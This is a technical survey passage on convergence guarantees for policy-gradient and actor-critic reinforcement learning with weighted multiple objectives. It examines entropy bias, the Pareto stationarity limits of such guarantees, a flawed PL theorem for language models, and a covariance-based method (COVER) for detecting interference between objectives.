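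### Deep networks

No comparable guarantee exists for deep networks as designers usually train them. The closest results cover general classes of functions under strong assumptions. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, bound the regret under changing weights over T episodes by a quantity of order

H √( C(1 + Γ) T )

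up to logarithms. C measures how hard it is for one exploration strategy to cover the states and actions that all the policies visit. Γ measures how much the best policies for different weights differ in what they visit. In the three-action problem, the three best policies never take the same action, so Γ has its highest possible value for three policies, which is 2. With fixed weights there is one best policy, and Γ is zero.

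The theorem requires that the function class contain the true values and that a Bellman update of any function in the class stay in the class. Nobody can normally check these conditions for a neural network. The theorem also assumes that every optimal policy's occupancy measure is a mix of those of a few basis policies. On a simulated Hopper robot, the average mismatch was 0.443 with three basis policies and 0.231 with 15. The paper also gives a bound for approximate mixes, but it still requires the other assumptions.

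Ordinary training methods such as PPO and GRPO also lack the bonus for rarely tried actions that these proofs rely on, so the argument about shrinking bonuses does not apply to them. Convergence rates for policy gradients rest on other assumptions.

When a language model writes an answer, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the transitions are known and don't have to be learned. The difficulty is finding long answers that earn a high reward. If we treat every possible text as a state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion states for two-token texts alone.

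The separate returns of a finished policy are much easier to establish than its distance from the best one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a designer can estimate all m returns to within g, with probability 1 − δ, by running the policy for

H² log(2m/δ) / (2g²)

fresh episodes. For 20 steps, ten objectives, an accuracy of 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 1,200 episodes. The number does not depend on the number of states or actions or on the type of network, and the estimates would reveal a policy that earns (0.8, 0.3) instead of (0.6, 0.6).

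## Judging whether gradient training will converge

The algorithms behind these data bounds estimate the transitions and then plan. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO instead follow the gradient of the weighted return, so they might stop at a policy far from the best one. In small problems with exact gradients, they provably avoid this, although they may take extremely long to converge. For neural networks, most proofs guarantee only that the gradient becomes small.

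### Why the weighted return is not concave

On a concave function, any point with zero gradient is a maximum. The value set is convex because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. But training adjusts the policy's parameters θ, and the occupancy measure is not linear in θ.

One cause is the softmax function, which turns parameters called logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

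In the three-action problem with equal weights, the weighted return is not concave in the policy's logits. If the policy has already ruled out the first action and the third action's logit is x higher than the second's, the return is 0.5 + 0.1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is 0.502 at x = −4 and 0.550 at x = 0, which average 0.526. At the midpoint, x = −2, the return is only 0.512, whereas a concave function would be at least as high there as the average. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use a similar example to prove the same result in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*.

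Longer episodes add a second cause. If an agent receives a reward of 1 only when it chooses A in two successive states, its expected return is the product of its probabilities of choosing A in each state. The return is 0 if it never chooses A, 1 if it always does, and 0.25 if it chooses A half the time in each state. Averaging the occupancy measures of the first two policies would give a return of 0.5.

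### Why small problems still converge

In a one-step problem, the gradient for each logit is the action's probability times its advantage. Let δ be the shortfall, the best weighted return minus the current one. The best action a* has an advantage of exactly δ, and a vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so

‖∇(w·J)‖ ≥ π(a*) δ

Mei and colleagues call this a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality because its strength depends on the current policy. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the gradient can be zero only if the shortfall is zero.

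The convergence rate follows in two steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each update raises the return by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient. If c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far, then

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ − (c²/5) δₜ²

The guaranteed improvement is proportional to δ², so progress slows as the policy gets better. Solving the recursion gives δₜ ≤ 5/(c²t), which is an O(1/t) rate. If training starts with A equally likely actions, the best action's probability never falls below 1/A, and the bound becomes 5A²/t.

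A bad starting point can delay convergence by thousands of updates. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on a problem with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

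Weights near a breakpoint also slow training. With weights (0.59, 0.41) in our three-action problem, the third action scores 0.60 and the first 0.59. If a policy starts by choosing these two equally often and never chooses the second, it needs about 1,660 updates with a step size of 2/5 to choose the third action 90% of the time. That is ten times as many as with equal weights. Meanwhile, safety rises from 0.30 to 0.54, but the weighted return rises by only 0.004. A flat weighted-return curve therefore does not show that the separate objectives have settled.

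### More states and much worse constants

For problems with many states, Mei and colleagues prove the same O(1/t) rate when each action in each state has its own logit, gradients are exact, and training episodes can start in any state. The last condition matters because a state that the agent never visits contributes nothing to the gradient. In their counterexample, the agent cannot move between states, so the policy never improves in a state where training never starts. They leave open whether episodes must be able to start in any state when the agent keeps reaching every state anyway, as the delivery robot does.

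The constant in the bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶. With 100 states, 10 actions, a discount factor γ of 0.95, and every state and action equally likely at the start, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 1, out of a maximum return of 20, only after at least 10¹⁵ updates.

This pessimism is partly justified. Mei and colleagues show that softmax policy gradient with step sizes of at most 1 eventually converges no faster than 1/t on any problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem that is far worse. It has at most three actions per state, and training starts uniformly over states and actions and uses exact gradients. Even so, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

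(c₁/η) |S|^( 2^( c₂/(1 − γ) ) )

updates, where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The problem contains a chain of key states with delayed rewards. Each key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the number of updates needed by the key state two places earlier. If one takes 1,000 updates, the key state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and continuing in steps of two, the next ones take at least about 5.6 million and 13 billion. The best action's probability can become extremely small during training, which makes the Łojasiewicz inequality almost useless. The example shows that exact gradients are not guaranteed to converge in a reasonable time in general, though real tasks need not look like this chain.

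### Natural policy gradient

The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so a good but rare action gets only a small push. Natural policy gradient corrects for this. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)ᵀ ]

which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's probabilities. With a separate logit for each state and action, the resulting update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times its advantage, and then rescales.

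The next table compares the two methods on the three-action problem with equal weights, equally likely actions at the start and a step size of 0.4. The figures for the ordinary gradient are approximate.

| Shortfall in weighted return | Third action's probability | Bound for ordinary gradient | Updates with ordinary gradient | Updates with natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 4,500 | 270 | 73 |
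| 0.001 | 99% | 45,000 | 1,850 | 133 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 450,000 | 16,900 | 190 |

For problems with many states, Li and colleagues cite a bound of order 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates for natural policy gradient to come within ε of the best return. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it requires exact action values. In the 100-state example, it gives about 400 updates for a shortfall of 1, ignoring constants.

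Li and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why PPO, which builds on natural policy gradient, works well in practice. But PPO replaces the matrix F with clipping and repeated steps on sampled data, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

### Faster convergence with entropy

An entropy bonus with coefficient τ changes the relationship between the gradient and the shortfall. Mei and colleagues prove that the squared gradient is then at least a multiple of δ, whereas before it was only a multiple of δ². With a constant that stays above zero, this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a function V with maximum V*, the condition is

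½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ( V* − V ), with μ > 0

Under this condition, each small enough update removes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining shortfall, even if the function is not concave. The shortfall therefore shrinks like e^(−Ct), which is called linear convergence.

For ordinary policy gradient, C depends on the smallest probability of any action. Entropy keeps this probability above zero, but it can still be tiny. With rewards of 0 and 1 in a one-step problem and τ = 0.01, the best policy makes the worse action e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the better one. Convergence is still linear, but the guaranteed C can be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

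Natural policy gradient largely avoids this. In a one-step problem, the entropy-regularised update is

log πₜ₊₁(a) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(a) + η r_w(a) + constant

Each update therefore multiplies the distance between the log-ratio of any two actions' probabilities and its final value by 1 − ητ, however rare the actions are. With η = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, this distance halves about every 17 updates. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves linear convergence for problems with many states if the action values are exact, and shows that small errors in these values do not destabilise the method.

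### Beyond tables

*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a linear rate for natural policy gradient when the policy uses features instead of a separate logit for every state and action. The guarantee holds up to an error that depends on how well the features fit.

*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, May 2026) extends the result for the ordinary gradient to continuous states and actions. It studies policies with probabilities proportional to exp(θ·g(s, a)), where g is a fixed list of features. The first of the proof's two main assumptions is that the regularised action values of every policy are linear in the features, apart from a term that depends only on the state. The linear Markov decision processes described earlier meet this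 condition for any fixed weights.

Second, no direction in parameter space may make a sizeable share of actions tie for the highest score. Under this condition, as the parameters grow, the policy concentrates on a vanishingly small share of actions, and the KL penalty towards the reference grows without limit. Training never increases the total penalised loss, so the parameters must stay bounded, which keeps the PL constant above zero. Trigonometric features can meet this condition, but some piecewise-linear features do not. In Chen and colleagues' example, a third of all actions can tie, and the penalty never exceeds log 3.

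The second assumption also excludes any finite set of actions, because even a single best action has positive probability under the reference distribution. The theorem therefore does not cover language models, which choose from a finite vocabulary. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

### The bias from entropy and the choice of τ

The regularised problem has a different best policy, π_τ. We can bound how much weighted return this costs. Let Ent(π) be the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropies. Since π_τ is best with the bonus,

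w·J(π_τ) + τ Ent(π_τ) ≥ V(w) + τ Ent(π*) ≥ V(w)

where π* is a best policy without the bonus. Entropy is at most log A at each step, so

V(w) − w·J(π_τ) ≤ τ log A / (1 − γ)

To come within ε of V(w), a designer can allow half of ε for the bias and half for unfinished training. This gives

τ = ε(1 − γ) / (2 log A)

With 10 actions, a discount of 0.95 and ε = 1, the formula gives τ = 0.011. The bound can be loose. In the three-action problem with equal weights and τ = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.11, but the actual loss is 0.042. With τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.011 and the actual loss is less than 0.00001.

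The bound is usually too loose to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, no discounting and τ = 0.001, it allows a loss of 10.8, although the reward may range only from 0 to 1. For a KL penalty towards a reference model, the same argument gives a more useful bound: the loss is at most τ log(1/q), where q is the reference model's probability of a best completion. If q = e⁻⁵⁰ and τ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.05.

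Mei and colleagues suggest two ways to remove the bias. One is to train with the entropy bonus until the best action is the most likely, then turn it off. In one-step problems, the second stage converges at a rate of O(1/t) that does not depend on the original starting point, but the bound on the first stage grows as e^(1/τ). The other is to reduce τ in proportion to 1/log t. They have only partial results for this, because the smallest action probability then falls towards zero and their proof of linear convergence fails.

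### Convergence from samples

All the rates so far count updates with exact gradients or values. With sampled data, the relevant measure is the number of samples the agent needs. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that no algorithm can do better than order 1/ε² samples, and several methods now reach this rate.

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) proves this bound, up to logarithmic factors, for natural policy gradient with several returns. Instead of inverting the Fisher matrix F, the algorithm finds the update direction by running stochastic gradient descent on a least-squares problem that fits the weighted advantages. The main difficulty the paper addresses is that, under nonlinear scalarisation, errors in the estimated returns bias the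 gradient. A weighted sum does not have this bias, because its derivatives are the fixed weights.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a critic together. Many older proofs hold the policy still while the critic catches up, whereas practical programs update both at every step. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, prove the 1/ε² rate for simultaneous updates, again up to logarithms. The guarantee applies to the final policy, not only to an average or a random choice of past policies. At each step their algorithm does the following:

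1. The actor moves a fraction of the way towards the policy proportional to π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ), which is a natural-gradient update.
2. The critic moves its estimate for the state and action just observed towards the reward plus γ times the current policy's estimated value in the next state.

The data come from a separate policy that tries every action. The main assumption is that some policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A task with a state the agent cannot leave, such as one where a robot can fall and never get up, violates this assumption unless the episode restarts. Earlier results often required every policy that training might produce to explore well, which a designer cannot check in advance. The new proof covers only tables of states and actions.

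Kumar and colleagues also reach 1/ε², but by adding a form of momentum to the critic and training it on randomly chosen recent samples, which reduces noise. In theory, the store of samples must keep growing throughout training, though they expect a fixed size to be enough in practice.

Their comparison with earlier work also shows why the meaning of ε needs checking. Several papers report needing 1/ε² samples to bring the squared gradient length below ε. But the shortfall is at most a constant times the gradient length, not its square. Guaranteeing a shortfall below a constant times ε therefore requires a squared length below ε², which takes 1/ε⁴ samples. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many samples, rather than the 4 times that 1/ε² would suggest.

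These guarantees may also allow individual runs to fail. Kumar and colleagues bound the expected return, and *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) points out that updating both networks at similar speeds does not guarantee that almost every run will be stable. Its method gets that stability by updating them at different speeds, and still achieves a sample complexity of 1/ε².

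### Why actor-critic training is not descent on one loss

Programs often add the policy loss and the critic loss and pass the total to one optimiser. This looks like ordinary minimisation of a single function, but it is not. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ and return J(θ), and the critic predicts a single number v. The program moves them in the directions

θ: J′(θ)  v: c₁( J(θ) − v )

If these were the slopes of one function, its two mixed second derivatives would be equal. The first slope does not depend on v, so its derivative with respect to v is zero. The derivative of the second slope with respect to θ is c₁J′(θ). These are equal only where J′(θ) = 0, so no such function exists.

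The mismatch arises because the critic treats observed returns as fixed targets, even though they depend on the policy. This is deliberate. If a program differentiated the whole objective J − (c₁/2)(J − v)² with respect to θ, it would obtain

J′(θ) [ 1 − c₁( J(θ) − v ) ]

With c₁ = 0.5, a return of 3 and a prediction of 0, the bracket is −0.5, so training would lower the return to make it easier to predict.

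Changes in the total loss therefore don't reliably show whether the policy is improving. When a better policy earns returns that the critic did not expect, the critic's loss goes up. Hamza and Chen instead track separate errors for the actor and the critic. Each error shrinks on its own, but the other disturbs it. Hamza and Chen prove that the shrinking outweighs the disturbances, which requires the actor's step to be smaller than the critic's by a fixed ratio.

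### Stationary points and Pareto stationarity

For neural networks, the usual guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves convergence to the best policy for policies stored as tables. For restricted classes of policies, however, its bounds include errors from the limits of the class and from differences between the states seen in training and those that matter.

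With several objectives, a policy is Pareto stationary if there are non-negative weights λ, summing to one, for which

Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Jᵢ(θ) = 0

Any stationary point of a weighted sum is Pareto stationary, since we can take λ = w. If the weights are all positive, no small change in θ can raise one objective at a nonzero rate without lowering another. A change that did so would also raise the weighted sum at a nonzero rate, as in the earlier proof of Pareto optimality, which is impossible because the sum's gradient is zero.

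Pareto stationarity is weaker than Pareto optimality because it compares a policy only with its immediate neighbours. Suppose a small network has one parameter p and three possible replies:

| Reply | Probability | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First | p² | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Second | (1 − p)² | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Third | 2p(1 − p) | (0, 0) |

Both returns equal 0.6p² + 0.5(1 − p)², which is lowest at p ≈ 0.45. If training starts at p = 0.4, the gradient pushes p towards 0, and the policy approaches returns of (0.5, 0.5). At p = 1, the same network would have returns of (0.6, 0.6), which is better on both objectives. No choice of weights helps, because the objectives do not conflict.

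Even for a tabular policy, a small gradient is weak evidence that training has come close to the best return. Suppose the three-action problem has a fourth action with rewards (0, 0), and the policy chooses it 99.7% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. With equal weights, the length of the gradient is only 0.0018, but the weighted return is 0.598 below the best. A program that stops when the gradient is shorter than 0.01 would stop at this policy.

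Several multi-objective methods have guarantees of this weaker kind. *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that about 1/ε³ samples per task are enough to find an approximately Pareto stationary policy. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence to the neighbourhood of a Pareto stationary point for any chosen weights. Neither result guarantees the best trade-off for a given set of weights.

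*Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a general function of M returns and reduces the number of samples needed for a gradient of length ε from order M⁴/ε⁴ to M³/ε³. For ten objectives and ε = 0.1, the number falls from 100 million to one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A fixed weighted sum is a single reward, so M can be 1.

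### The PL theorem for language models

Lu and Jiang try to prove a stronger guarantee for language models trained on a combined score. They treat each completion y of L tokens as one action with score s(y), and let V be the model's expected score on one prompt. Their theorem states that V satisfies the PL inequality under three assumptions:

- **Scores:** no score is larger than B in absolute value, and one completion, y*, scores strictly higher than all the others.
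- **Token probabilities:** no token's probability exceeds 1 − ε unless the policy is already optimal.
- **Gradients:** within any completion, the gradient contributions of different tokens point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least c > 0.

The constant in the theorem is

μ = (1/2B) [ p*/(1 − p*) · s(y*) γ − 2Bσ_max ]

where p* is the model's probability of y*. The numbers σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which the network's parameters can affect its logits (the singular values of the logit Jacobian). Apart from a factor that is almost exactly 1 for realistic vocabularies, γ = εσ_min√(cL). The first term in the bracket represents the pull towards the best completion, and the second is a worst-case allowance for all the others.

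Lu and Jiang note that μ can become zero or negative when p* is small or the network is badly conditioned. In fact, the second assumption makes it negative for every suboptimal policy. If no token has a probability above 1 − ε, a completion of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴸ. This implies

p*/(1 − p*) ≤ 1/(Lε)

Since s(y*) ≤ B and c ≤ 1, the first term in the bracket is at most Bσ_min/√L. The second term is 2Bσ_max, which is at least twice as large. The omitted factor is never above 1.42, so μ is negative even with that factor included. The inequality then always holds, because a squared length can't be less than a negative number.

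For example, with L = 100, ε = 0.01 and the most favourable values for everything else, μ can be positive only if p* is above 95%, but the second assumption limits p* to 37%. That assumption also cannot hold near the end of successful training, when the probabilities of the best completion's tokens approach 1.

The proof has another gap. It derives a lower bound on the gradient's length, ‖∇V‖ ≥ μ(V* − V), but the PL condition requires a lower bound on the squared length. For a shortfall V* − V of 0.01 and μ = 1, the derived bound guarantees a gradient length of at least 0.01, but the PL condition requires at least 0.14. Even with a positive μ, the proof would give only the kind of inequality that led to the O(1/t) rate.

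Any fix that gives a positive constant for all policies must exclude some simple cases. For example, if a completion is a single token and every token has its own logit, the problem is the one-step problem that Mei and colleagues studied. They proved a lower bound of order 1/t, which rules out linear convergence.

The first assumption is also restrictive, because two completions tie at a breakpoint and all correct answers may share the top score when rewards are pass-or-fail. The theorem treats each prompt separately, while training follows the average gradient over many prompts. If two prompts have equal and opposite gradients, the average is zero even when the model could do better on both.

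The theorem therefore cannot explain why the same training works on one model and stalls on another, although Lu and Jiang propose that it does. Part of their explanation has independent support, because in a one-step problem the guaranteed gradient is weak when the best action is rare. Sampling eight completions per prompt gives only a 0.8% chance of drawing one whose probability is 0.001. Designers can check for this problem before training by measuring how often the starting model produces a high-scoring completion.

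### What each guarantee requires

| Setting | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What practice violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient in a table | Exact gradients, training can start in every state | Best weighted return at O(1/t), with a possibly enormous constant | Gradients come from samples, and networks share parameters between states |
| Natural policy gradient in a table | Exact action values | Within ε after order 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates | Values are estimates, and PPO only approximates the update |
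| Policy gradient with entropy in a table | Exact gradients, training can start in every state, fixed τ > 0 | Linear convergence, with a bias of at most τ log A/(1 − γ) | Many language-model programs omit the bonus |
| Policy gradient with entropy and fixed features | Action values linear in the features, no large ties between actions, infinitely small steps | Linear convergence to the best regularised return | Vocabularies are finite, and networks learn their features |
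| Sampled natural policy gradient | Smooth concave scalarisation, which includes weighted sums, among other conditions | Within ε after about 1/ε² samples | PPO and GRPO do not solve for the natural-gradient direction |
| Simultaneous actor-critic in a table | Some policy connects all states, and the data cover every action | Final policy within ε after about 1/ε² samples | Critics are networks, and data usually come from recent policies |
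| General networks | Smooth objectives and well-behaved gradient estimates | A nearly Pareto stationary policy, which another policy may dominate | Clipping and adaptive optimisers change the update |
| Language models under the PL theorem | Unique best completion, limited token probabilities, aligned gradients | None, because μ is negative | Correct answers often tie, and token probabilities approach 1 |

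## Finding out why one objective falls while the weighted sum rises

Convergence results for a weighted sum concern the weighted return, so one objective can decline throughout a run that goes exactly as the theory promises. Cross-objective interference is the name for this pattern, in which training improves some objectives while another gets worse. Lu and Jiang say that an objective suffers from it when two conditions hold:

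- It falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered during the run, and by more than its usual step-to-step noise.
- At least one other objective improves after that peak.

An objective that only levels off does not meet the definition. The definition applies whatever the cause of the fall, so it includes both trade-offs that follow from the designer's weights and failures of training, which need different remedies.

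### The covariance law

Consider one small update on a single prompt. As in the earlier analysis of KL-penalised steps, it multiplies the probability of each completion y by exp(η s(y)) and rescales, where s = w·r is the weighted score and η is the step size. For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, so the new probabilities are

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [ 1 + η( s(y) − s̄ ) ]

where s̄ is the average score. Multiplying by the reward rₘ and adding over all completions gives the change in objective m:

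change in Jₘ ≈ η Σ p(y) rₘ(y) ( s(y) − s̄ ) = η Cov(rₘ, s)

The error is of order η². With many prompts, we take the covariance within each prompt and average over prompts. This is Lu and Jiang's covariance law, which says that an objective rises if completions with high weighted scores also tend to do well on it, and falls if they tend to do badly.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

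Cov(rₘ, s) = wₘ Var(rₘ) + Σ wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other objectives. The first term is never negative, so only the other rewards can push objective m down. If we multiply each objective's covariance by its weight and add them all up, we get Var(s), which is also never negative. To first order, the weighted sum therefore rises even when one of its parts falls.

With only two completions, a and b, the covariance is

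p(1 − p) ( rₘ(a) − rₘ(b) ) ( s(a) − s(b) )

where p is the probability of either one. Suppose a policy in the three-action problem picks the first action, (1, 0), 98% of the time and the third, (0.6, 0.6), the other 2%. With equal weights the third action scores 0.1 more, so at η = 1 each update multiplies its odds by e^0.1.

| Updates | Share of third action | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Covariance of helpfulness with the score |
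|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.0008 |
| 20 | 13% | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.51 | −0.0046 |
| 40 | 53% | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.0100 |
| 60 | 89% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.0039 |
| 80 | 98% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.0006 |

Training correctly lowers helpfulness by more than a third, because the third action is the best one under equal weights and the policy started too far towards helpfulness. The covariance has the right sign throughout, but its size does not show how much further helpfulness will fall, because it is about as small at the start as at the end.

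Helpfulness's own variance contributes 0.16w₁p(1 − p) to the change in helpfulness, and its covariance with safety contributes −0.24w₂p(1 − p). Helpfulness therefore rises only if w₁ is above 0.6, the breakpoint between these two actions.

### Clipping and ordinary gradients

PPO and GRPO do not take this idealised step, so Lu and Jiang replace the score with each completion's actual weight in the update. This weight is the completion's advantage times its probability ratio, averaged over tokens, with clipped tokens counted as zero.

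Clipping can change the sign of the covariance between an objective's rewards and the advantages. Suppose four completions have correctness rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0) and advantages of (1.5, −1, 0, −0.5). At the start of the batch the covariance is 0.125, so correctness should rise. Once the first completion's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping sets its weight in the gradient to zero. If the other ratios have barely moved, the covariance is then about −0.06.

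Lu and Jiang prove that a small enough natural-gradient step with clipping does not lower an objective if the unclipped step would raise it by more than clipping could take away. If the update includes KL or entropy terms, the increase must be large enough to outweigh their effect as well.

The restriction to natural gradients matters because ordinary gradient steps give more weight to common actions. If a policy in the three-action problem picks the actions 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, helpfulness has a covariance of +0.0004 with the equally weighted score. An ordinary gradient step still lowers helpfulness by about 0.00017 times the step size.

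### How common interference is

Lu and Jiang compare nine ways of combining objectives across six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five work on the rewards: the plain weighted sum, dynamic weighting, a Lagrangian method, a smooth Tchebycheff function and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, work on the gradients or losses of the separate objectives.

The main test uses MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and gives equal weight to three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy requires the right final answer. Clarity requires visible steps and a marked answer. Conciseness requires a response shorter than the run's average training response so far.

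Together with COVER, the researchers' own method, this makes ten methods on three small models. Without clipping, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Only one was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Clipping made little difference: the counts for the three models were ten, nine and one. (These add up to 20, although the paper's text gives 21.)

On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, all ten methods met the definition. Under nine of them, accuracy peaked at 0.53 to 0.58 and then fell by 0.10 to 0.16, ending below its starting value of 0.48. Under the tenth, PAMA, accuracy fell by only 0.04 because the policy hardly changed, but the run still qualified. The number of qualifying runs is therefore a poor measure of how serious the falls were.

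Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, while answers shrank to about 100 tokens. On a third, Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Its answers also became shorter but still averaged about 650 tokens, so it may never have reached the lengths at which accuracy suffers. The study does not test this explanation. Lu and Jiang offer a theorem to explain the difference between models, but it cannot do so because its constant is negative.

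More elaborate methods were not generally more reliable. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the Tchebycheff method collapsed to one-token answers and PAMA collapsed to maximum-length answers. Only the plain weighted sum, dynamic weighting and COVER kept all three objectives above 0.69.

### Training one objective at a time

The most informative experiment is a control in which Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each MATH-500 objective alone and on all three together, for 315 steps.

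| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Final conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0 | 0.153 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy held up when trained alone, so the other objectives caused most of its decline in the joint run. Conciseness is a more likely cause than clarity, because training on conciseness alone produced two-token answers that were never right, while training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89.

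The 15% threshold in the definition also comes from the control. Runs on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, and the joint runs lost 23% to 45%. This wide gap reduces the usual risk of choosing a threshold from the data it will classify.

The control does not show that joint training failed. The equally weighted average of the three final scores is 0.77 for the joint run and 0.68 for the run on accuracy alone. Scoring both runs' conciseness against the same average length, from either run, would probably widen that gap. By the earlier exchange-rate argument, shortening an answer raises the weighted sum under equal weights unless it turns a certain success into a certain failure. Much of this interference may therefore be the trade-off that the weights specify.

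### Where the law fails as a warning

Watching for negative covariances does not reliably catch interference early, as the logs of the plain weighted sum show.

| Dataset and objective | Steps with a negative covariance | Score at the start | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), accuracy | 0% | 0.080 | 0.848 |
| Short programs (MBPP), pass rate | 0% | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| Summaries (XSum), coverage | 1.9% | 0.241 | 0.054 |
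| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), helpfulness | 28.6% | 0.390 | 0.717 |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), harmlessness | 43.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Coverage, the share of a reference summary's content that the model reproduces, collapsed with hardly any warning. Helpfulness nearly doubled despite frequent false warnings of a decline. On MATH-500, the smoothed covariance for accuracy usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, even though accuracy fell about 0.15 from its peak.

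The law describes one small, idealised step. If it held exactly at every step, an objective whose covariance was always positive could not decline. In real training, such an objective can still decline because second-order errors accumulate over hundreds of steps, ordinary gradients depart from the ideal update, and the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, which a covariance within each prompt cannot capture. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, with a single reward, learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely. This effect was strongly correlated with a decline in pass@k, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts.

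The size of the covariance is more useful for following progress. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 during the 35 steps in which accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off.

### COVER

COVER turns the law into a controller that changes the weights during training. After each policy update, it does the following for every objective:

1. Calculate the covariance between the objective's reward and the completions' clipped weights, averaged over the batch.
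2. Update a running average that gives the new value a weight of 0.1.
3. If the running average is below a chosen target, multiply the objective's weight by the exponential of 0.05 times the shortfall.

The default targets on MATH-500 are 0.15 for accuracy and 0.05 for each of the other two objectives. If accuracy's running average stays at 0.05, its weight grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

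With these targets, COVER made no measurable difference. Final accuracy was 0.353, against 0.359 for the plain weighted sum. Higher accuracy targets did help the 1.5B model:

| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
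| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or higher, so the weight rose at every step. At these settings, COVER acts as a schedule that steadily favours accuracy. A fair test would compare it with a fixed accuracy weight of similar size, but Lu and Jiang report such a comparison only for IFEval. COVER scored higher there than its own average weights held fixed on following constraints (0.714 against 0.676), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

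The right target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall. Training with that target ended at an accuracy of 0.45, compared with 0.30 with fixed weights and 0.28 with a target of 0.20.

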